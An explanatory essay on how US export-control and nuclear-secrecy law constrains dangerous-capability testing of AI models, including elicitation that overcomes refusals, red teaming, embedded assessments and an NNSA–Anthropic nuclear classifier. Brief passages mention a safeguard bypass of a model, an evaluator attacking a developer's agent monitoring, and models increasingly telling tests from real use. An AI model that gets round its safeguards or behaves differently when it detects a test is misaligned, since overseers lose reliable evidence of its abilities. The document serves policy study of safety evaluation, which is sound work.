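# Legal limits on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities

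## What dangerous-capability testing involves and where the law touches it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. These evaluations usually cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and attacks on computer networks. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in answer to written requests (prompts). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

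Most laws that affect these tests were written for other purposes, such as keeping weapons knowledge from foreign states, punishing hackers or protecting trade secrets. An evaluator is anyone who runs such a test, whether on the developer's staff, under contract, at a university or in a government institute. An evaluator who tries to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is doing what a criminal would do, though for a good reason, and the law does not always treat the two differently.

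### How a test runs

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what obstacles they face. One example is a novice who wants to make a toxin but lacks laboratory skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its checklist roughly follows the order of the work, beginning with the capability at issue and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" that capability.

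Experts then write tasks. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with a US government centre. Experts chose questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then ran about 30 models on the set. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

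In other tests, the model does more than answer questions. An evaluator may ask it to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and draft a matching laboratory protocol, or to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Such stand-ins, called proxy tasks, are safer but less accurate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that success on a proxy does not always predict success on the real task, and they want researchers to measure how well each proxy predicts before relying on it.

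Evaluators next try to draw out the system's best performance, a step called elicitation. Developers train their public models to refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect only the refusals. Evaluators reword prompts, give the model software tools, allow repeated attempts, or retrain it on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Sometimes the developer supplies a version without the refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists such techniques as ways to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". This step overlaps heavily with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour.

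The evaluator records the prompts and outputs, and an expert or a second model grades them. A raw score means little alone, so evaluators compare it with a baseline, often human performance. Vaccaro and colleagues favour trials in which some participants attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search and others can also use the AI. The second group's performance divided by the first group's is the "uplift", so a ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. The developer then compares the result with a threshold above which it promises stronger safeguards or a delay.

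The last step is to report the results. A full account of a successful test could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version and show them to an independent body, such as a government institute. The report then includes a statement from that body.

### Who runs the tests in late 2026

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026). Staff evaluators can test a model during training and fix a weakness before anyone outside sees it.

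Outside organisations test models by agreement with the developer. They include consultancies, such as Deloitte and Accenture, and nonprofits, such as SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR accepts free use of models from AI companies but no payment. Most outside organisations have worked through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering.

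*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of access "black-box" because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. "White-box" access would expose the model's internals and allow fine-tuning. Evaluators also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and received four, although a standard adopted by several evaluators states that 20 or more are often necessary.

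Embedded assessment, a closer arrangement, spread in the autumn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. METR had tried it at Anthropic in March, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic began giving a METR team ongoing access of this kind in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

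The term "employee-like" overstates the access OpenAI gives its assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one researcher complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not pre-approved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will mostly examine whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them if they did not, so the work is only loosely related to weapons.

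Government institutes also depend on the developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the partner in DualChem. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing the most capable models, but it is voluntary. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISSI may have stopped publishing assessments and may lack a permanent head, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary from November.

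Independent researchers who have no special access agreement, whether at universities or working on their own, use the public product on the same terms as every other customer. Its safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and its usage caps may allow too few trials for statistically reliable results.

The law affects these groups differently. A developer's permission protects a contractor from that developer's claim that the contractor broke its usage rules, but no developer can authorize anyone to possess illegal images or nuclear secrets.

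### Three points at which a test produces hazardous material

A good test question can itself be hazardous. To test whether a model can correct a failed step in making ricin, a poison from castor beans, the evaluator has to describe the step and the failure, and some of that information may not be public. The answer is the more obvious hazard, because a model that passes has written the recipe or working attack code. The report then repeats the same material, which an expert has sorted and marked as correct.

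*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) identifies possible violations of US export law at all three points. That law can require a licence before an evaluator shows certain material to a foreign colleague, even in the same office. Other laws can also apply at these points, because they often define an offence by what someone holds or does. Under such laws, the person's reasons matter only as an exception or a defence, if they matter at all.

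An evaluator's legal position can depend on the test's result, which nobody knows beforehand, and it is worst when the test finds a dangerous capability. If asked about ricin, a weak model produces confident nonsense, which no law controls, while a strong model given the same prompt may produce controlled information.

### Three kinds of legal limit

Some laws limit testing by exposing the evaluator to prosecution, a fine or a lawsuit. Examples include export controls and laws against hacking and possessing abuse images. Where these laws have an effect, they keep anyone from running the test.

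Confidentiality restricts evaluators after the test has been run. They may not disclose the results without permission, either because the information is a state secret or because a contract forbids it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

Some limits are bans with an exception. A relevance exception permits an otherwise forbidden inquiry if it is relevant to an approved purpose. For instance, a 2011 Florida law barred doctors from asking patients about guns unless the question was relevant to care or safety. A good-faith exception permits an otherwise forbidden act if the person honestly did it for an approved purpose, such as safety research. As written, these are the mildest limits because they leave honest work lawful, but their practical effect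 depends on who later decides what was relevant or honest.

### How a lawful test gets dropped

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear that a court or an agency will treat it as unlawful. Even a small risk can be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe, meaning a single test question or task, is worth 1 to the evaluator, who thinks there is a 5% chance that it falls outside a good-faith exception and would bring a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 5, five times the probe's value, so the evaluator drops the probe even though it is very probably legal.

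With these figures, the chance of a penalty would have to fall below 1% before the probe was worth running. A public gain of 50 from the answer would not change this, because the evaluator bears the penalty while other people get most of the benefit. One remedy is for legislators to lower the penalty. Another is for someone with authority to state clearly that the probe is allowed, which is the idea behind a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that nobody will punish or sue over conduct that meets stated conditions.

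Real evaluators do not calculate like this, and a company with a large legal department will judge the odds differently from a doctoral student. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the grey areas of export law "could chill" legitimate work, but they base this on legal reasoning about incentives and do not count abandoned tests.

### What a missing probe does to the result

Legal risk rises as a task comes closer to the real harm, so evaluators who drop tasks to avoid that risk keep the stand-ins and drop the direct questions. Dropping tasks at random would do only modest damage, because the test would be smaller and have a wider margin of error. For example, a hypothetical test might have 100 tasks and a threshold of 45%, above which the developer must add safeguards.

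| | Tasks | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-ins | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Direct tasks | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| Full test | 100 | 49% | 49 |
| Test without the direct tasks | 70 | 40% | 28 |

The model would score above the threshold on the full test but scores below it on the lawyer-approved version, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. The lawyer-approved version could instead overstate the model's capability, if the model did worse on direct tasks than on stand-ins, but nobody can know which error occurred without running the tasks that the evaluator left out.

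Even a complete test gives only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure may mean only that the evaluator did not find the right method. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of common software flaws in one test. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which has made the problem worse.

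A clean result is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill when the test was less likely to detect that skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance the model has the skill, and that the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would detect the skill nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9%. If the evaluator has dropped the direct probes and the test would now detect it only four times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 38%, though the two results can look the same in a published report.

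Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation for misuse is reassuring only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. A legal limit that binds only the evaluators makes that harder, because criminals have no reason to drop the direct probes.

Whether a particular law is bad depends on what it provides, whom it deters, how good the evidence of deterrence is, what the limit protects, and what legislators, agencies or companies have already done about it. Evidence of deterrence is usually the hardest to get, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record and those who complain loudest may have an interest in lighter rules. OpenAI, for example, listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in an October 2025 submission to the White House. It was well placed to know about such obstacles, but it also had such an interest.

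Two American gun laws help with that difficulty because their effects have a longer record than those of any limit on AI testing. In 1996 Congress attached a condition to federal money for research on gun injuries, and in 2011 Florida passed its law on doctors' questions about guns. In both cases, people who wanted to learn about a danger had to judge how close they could come to a legal limit, and courts and researchers have since had years to examine what they did.

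## Export controls and tests for help with biological weapons

American export law covers information as well as goods, so showing a test result to a foreign colleague can require a licence. This matters for biological tests of AI models because many of the specialists best able to write and grade them are Canadian, British or from EU countries.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). One test can produce material that falls under both.

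### What each set of rules controls

The EAR covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It also controls "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use those items. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of influenza or ricin.

Whether an exporter needs a licence for such information depends largely on the destination. Certain biological technologies need no licence if they go to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. For other destinations, the exporter usually has to apply to BIS unless a licence exception applies. One exception, GOV, allows transfers to a foreign agency that works with the US or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation, but only for that agency's official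 use. This might help a developer share results with a foreign government's testing institute, but not with the developer's own foreign staff.

The ITAR is narrower and much stricter. It covers military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the "technical data" needed to design, produce or operate it. Almost any transfer of technical data to a foreign person requires the State Department's authorisation. The ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but these exclude controlled information on biological agents. Even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax could count as an export.

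Both sets of rules define controlled information by its content, so they apply whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a small test of whether models produce such information. The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. An expert who had judged what counts as technical data for the State Department helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

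Nobody built anything from the models' answers to check whether they were correct. The institute has also not disclosed the categories, so readers can't draw conclusions specific to biology from the test's result. But the test used none of the tricks that evaluators routinely use to get around models' refusals.

### Deemed exports and the exclusions

A deemed export is the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The rule can apply when an American evaluator shows a foreign colleague a test question, transcript or report, or when the foreign colleague does the testing. Developers often give staff early versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, and a foreign employee might get controlled information from one.

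According to Just Security, the company is probably the exporter in that case because it decides who can use the model. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not intend to export anything.

Both sets of rules exclude some public information. The EAR excludes "published" information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, including from a public website. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower and covers only particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so a web page could be exempt from the EAR but not the ITAR. Fundamental research is also excluded. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a forum post that favours wider use of these laws, quotes the EAR's condition that the results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community".

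Confidential test results usually meet none of these conditions, because the developer sends the transcripts only to a few named people. A model that combines scattered findings into a working procedure, rather than repeating a textbook, may also have written something that nobody has published.

Responsible reporting makes export controls harder to avoid, because the hazardous details that McCaslin and colleagues would leave out of a public report remain controlled. A university group that planned to publish its work could claim the fundamental research exclusion for most of it, but probably not for the parts it intended to withhold.

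### One set of results and a British colleague

Suppose an American red-teamer in Washington tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons and emails the results to a colleague in Palo Alto who is a British citizen on a temporary work visa. Under the deemed export rule, the email counts as an export to the UK, and whether the sender needs a license depends on what the results contain.

| Content of the results | Rules that apply | What the sender needs |
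|---|---|---|
| A bare score, or an answer copied from a published textbook | Probably neither | Nothing |
| An unpublished method for producing ricin | EAR | Usually no licence, because the UK belongs to the Australia Group |
| An unpublished method for turning anthrax spores into a weapon | ITAR | Authorisation from the State Department |

If the colleague were South African, the ricin method would probably need a BIS licence too, because South Africa is not in the Australia Group.

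The sender must first work out which row applies. Just Security estimates that an expert needs hours to classify a piece of technical information, and a long transcript could contain all three kinds of content. The sender also cannot do this work before the test.

If the results include the anthrax method, the State Department's initial authorisation can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks. A month has about 21 business days, and SecureBio had only four with GPT-6 Astra, so the British colleague might well see the results after the model's release. The sender could avoid the delay by sending only the score, but then the colleague could not check whether the answer on anthrax was right.

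The problem is smaller for a permanent team than this example suggests. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a developer that applies early has to wait only once for each person. The wait is more of a problem for a new recruit or a specialist brought in to answer a single question. The State Department's authorisations also cover specified data, and an evaluator has to specify the data before knowing what the model will write.

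Companies can also manage their foreign employees' access with a Technology Control Plan, under which they screen staff, restrict access, log the use of internal models and conduct regular audits. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors have done this for years. It would be harder for a small nonprofit with no export lawyer.

### The ban on support for weapons work

A developer could avoid the deemed export rule by using only American evaluators, but a separate part of the EAR would still apply, because it governs what "U.S. persons" do wherever they are. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), forbids a US person, without a licence, to "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes performing any "contract, service,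 or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work. CSET's *Don’t Forget the Catch-All* points out that the term "U.S. person" also covers companies.

Until 2021, the ban was narrower, and an activity needed a licence if the person knew that it "will directly assist" weapons work. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this to "will support" in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) and added the list of activities that count as support. It explained that a 2018 statute allowed it to control "activities that may support" such weapons.

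The same rule made clear that the ban on support for biological weapons applies even when the items involved are outside the EAR, so an evaluator cannot safely assume that working from published papers is a defence. The section mentions the exclusions for published information and fundamental research only in connection with a different paragraph, on advanced computer chips. No licence exception applies to the ban.

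Suppose an American evaluator gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the evaluator has not assisted in the "design" of a biological weapon, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. They add that the agency should not treat honest efforts to prevent misuse as help with a weapon.

The regulation gives this reading some support. The ban concerns help with making weapons, and in an evaluation nobody is trying to make one. BIS must also refuse a licence if the help would make a "material contribution" to a weapon, which suggests the drafters were thinking of practical help to a real weapons effort.

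The word "may" complicates Bloomfield and colleagues' reading. The clause can apply to an evaluator who knows only that the work may assist a weapons effort, and a transcript with a working procedure may assist anyone who steals it. The regulation also has no good-faith exception. Their reading is still the more natural one, and it is hard to imagine a prosecutor charging an evaluator who had kept the results secure. But they expect the clause to deter people, because BIS has not confirmed their reading and a researcher who relies on it could go to prison if it is wrong.

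An evaluator can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion on whether a transaction needs a licence and whether the agency is likely to grant one. The opinion does not bind BIS to issue a licence later. BIS can also notify a particular person that an activity needs a licence. Under the regulation, a person who has received no such notice must still comply.

### Requests for an exception

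OpenAI raised the problem with the White House on 27 October 2025, in a letter from its chief global affairs officer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). Most of the letter's 11 pages are about electricity, manufacturing and building data centres, and the request on export controls is a single bullet point. OpenAI asks BIS and the State Department's directorate for general authorisations covering exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or for confirmation that companies do not need them. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without a "lengthy license approval process". The nuclear work would also be subject to a separate law on Restricted Data, which neither agency administers.

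In the letter, Lehane does not say whether OpenAI has ever applied for a licence, how long it has waited for one, or which tests it has delayed or cut.

Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues made a more limited proposal. They want both agencies to issue guidance explaining which licences evaluators should use and guaranteeing a response within a set time. The guidance should also confirm that a genuine biosecurity evaluation needs no licence under the ban on support. They then propose an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without a separate licence each time. The conditions could include limits on the specialists' nationality, staff screening, record-keeping and government audits.

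Confirming that the ban does not cover honest testing would be the least risky of these steps, because it would not give any foreign national access to anything. The licence exception is riskier because it would let more people see weapons information without an official checking each case. Its safety would depend heavily on the screening.

Neither agency appears to have done any of this by early December 2026. The eCFR text of 13 August 2026 contains no exception for AI testing, and the section's list of amendments ends in January 2025, before OpenAI wrote its letter. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a large new rule on AI, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but its summary deals with chips and data centres and does not mention safety testing. The rule also removes a control on model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves,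 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No public guidance or exemption from the State Department has come to light either, although both agencies could have answered individual companies privately.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce applied export law to AI models themselves. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the letter, confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

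Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

The government was concerned about hacking rather than biology. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the bypass it had seen demonstrated revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

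Commerce eased the controls on 26 June by allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

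Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

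Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

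Under the ordinary rules, the British colleague can use a model freely as long as it produces nothing controlled. If access is itself an export, as this theory holds, the colleague might need a licence before entering any prompt, even to test harmless skills. Commerce withdrew the order without settling the point. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that Commerce's November rule extends BIS's reach over remote access to chips, although the agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The rule does not settle whether access to a model is an export, but it suggests that BIS is not returning to its older position.

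### Has export law stopped any tests?

There is little direct evidence that export controls have held back this testing. Bloomfield and colleagues predict that developers will limit some tests to Americans, or cut back biological testing altogether, when compliance becomes too slow or complicated. The predictions are sensible, but the article documents no test that a developer narrowed, delayed or abandoned. They treat OpenAI's letter as a sign that the obstacles are real. The letter does show that a major developer objected to the rules, but it contains no example of a test they affected.

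The sources of the argument also overlap. Two of Bloomfield's co-authors run the Law Reform Institute, which carried out the test described in Just Security. The two articles are therefore closer to one legal opinion than to two independent ones. That opinion may still be right, and its authors know the field well (one worked on export controls at the State Department), but fewer people have studied the question than the number of publications suggests.

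However, export law had not ended cooperation with foreign evaluators by the time Fable 5 was released. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. It does not say whether it needed a licence, or whether the British testers saw any biological material. The GOV exception may also make such testing easier for a government institute than for a private specialist.

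The June order is the clearest documented case of export law keeping foreign evaluators from using a model. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence, for testing or anything else, but there is no public report of a test stopping because of it. Because the order was an explicit government instruction, it is not evidence of whether unclear rules make people drop lawful tests on their own.

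The companies probably have better evidence. They know how often they have applied for licences for biological testing, how long the agencies took to reply, and whether they have kept foreign specialists off particular projects. OpenAI could have included this information in its letter. Until a developer publishes such evidence, the claim that export law weakens biological testing is plausible but unproven.

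### What the controls protect

A country or terrorist group that wants biological weapons needs know-how as well as materials. The EAR bans support for weapons programmes partly because lists of controlled items cannot cover everything such a programme might use. CSET explains that the ban stops an American from helping even when none of the equipment, software or information involved is American or on any list. A loosely written exception for "research" could help the people the ban is meant to stop.

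Test results deserve some of this protection, because a graded transcript is more useful to an attacker than the same answer mixed in with a model's mistakes. The deemed export rule accounts for people taking knowledge with them when they go home. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* argues for reading the fundamental research exclusion narrowly, so that it does not cover some of the most dangerous biological material.

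Export law may also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export, even if the user tricked the model into answering. Civil liability is strict, so a developer cannot avoid it by choosing not to test its model. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this argument and say the risk should make companies more careful about evaluating their models, provided they can do so without breaking the same laws.

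The strength of this incentive depends on enforcement. The Law Reform Institute used plain questions to get what was probably technical data from four developers' public models, yet neither Just Security nor Bloomfield and colleagues cite a penalty against an AI company for its model's output to a foreign user. If developers see no penalties, the rules give them little reason to test. If the agencies began enforcing the rules against public models, developers would have more reason to test but would still need permission to show some results to their foreign experts. An exception for vetted evaluators would remove most of the need for permission without weakening developers' liability for what they release to the public.

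## Nuclear secrecy and tests that only governments can run

An export exemption for vetted evaluators would do little for AI tests involving nuclear weapons information, because a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, controls that information. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies or removes it.

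Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from the moment someone thinks of it, as an EBSCO reference article explains. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *Born Classified*, a newspaper column on press law, that under the government's theory, the government does not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. A physicist who works out part of a weapon's design from library books may therefore hold a state secret, and so may someone whose chatbot works it out.

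### The penalties and who decides

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". A person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used for either purpose, the section's maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

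An honest evaluator who gets a weapons secret out of a model has therefore not committed the acquisition offence, but risks committing the disclosure offence by showing the answer to a colleague or printing it in a report. The disclosure section has no exception for research or safety testing, so the evaluator's protection depends on what "reason to believe" means.

Current federal regulations soften the idea of born secrecy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether information that a private person generated in the United States is Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and neither official can delegate it. The department must then announce the decision publicly, although the regulations let it leave out all the details.

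This makes an evaluator less likely to break the law by accident, but it does not remove the risk. The regulation settles who decides what is secret but does not narrow the Act's definition, so a prosecutor could argue that the information was secret all along. It also excludes work under government contracts, which fund some evaluators. An evaluator who wants certainty can ask the department to check their work, but the best-known people to do so ended up in court.

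### The Progressive case

In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the small monthly magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and the department offered to help rewrite that portion. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

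The defendants argued that the information was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government replied that some of it was new. It also claimed the power to censor public information if someone had combined it in a way that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government on 26 March. He accepted that some of the secret passages repeated facts from scattered public sources, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public, and that it described the weapon more accurately and fully than anything in print. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and make the right educated guesses.

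Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a "do-it yourself" guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many scientists. He knew of no earlier American order that had stopped a publication in this way, but he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine could be corrected later, unlike one that led to nuclear war.

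The order was preliminary. In June, the same court held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift it. Other publications then printed the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No court gave a final ruling on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private person's own work as born secret.

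Two parts of the ruling matter for AI testing. Warren found that the defendants had "reason to believe" publication would injure the country, although the editor was convinced it would help. Good motives may therefore not protect an evaluator who publishes a dangerous transcript, at least after an official has warned against it. Warren also credited Morland with the skill of combining scattered facts into a correct account, which is close to what a language model does when it answers a technical question. A developer therefore cannot rule out secret output simply by keeping secret documents out of the training data.

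### Why an outsider cannot grade the answers

Suppose a university team asks a model how to solve a design problem in a nuclear weapon, and the model gives three different solutions. The team has no clearance, so it does not know which solution works, or whether weapons designers really face that problem. It can check the physics against textbooks, but textbooks leave out the most important answers.

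Hiring someone who knows the classified answers does not solve this. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original text, because it tells readers which of many claims is true. The rule does not mention chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a chatbot offers three solutions and a weapons scientist marks the second as correct, the scientist has confirmed a design that was only a guess.

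A proper answer key for a test of nuclear weapons knowledge would be Restricted Data. Some of the questions would be too, and an evaluator could not send those to a model on a developer's ordinary servers without disclosing them to the developer. An outside team can still test a model's knowledge of general nuclear physics, or whether it refuses to discuss weapons at all. These tests are only indirect substitutes for weapons-related tasks, which most evaluators have no legal way to add.

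Nuclear secrecy is a stronger limit than the uncertainty in export law, because an evaluator without clearance could not do the work even if undeterred by legal risk. Anthropic has also said that it is hard for a private company to evaluate nuclear risks alone because the information is so sensitive.

### How the government tests for the companies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has people who can write test questions and grade the answers. It began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an official calling such testing a "national security imperative". In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test the safety of AI in classified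 settings.

After NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it without giving the company any secrets. The NNSA listed signs that separate talk about developing a weapon from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into the classifier.

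Anthropic, in turn, did not want to hand its users' conversations to a security agency, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were right. Anthropic then used it on a percentage of real Claude traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers,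 who did not know it was running.

### How much the figures prove

If the classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts in the test set, made no other errors and was wrong on 3.8% of the whole set, then about 73% of the prompts were worrying. Worrying prompts make up a far smaller share of real traffic. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, and most of those are presumably about homework or politics.

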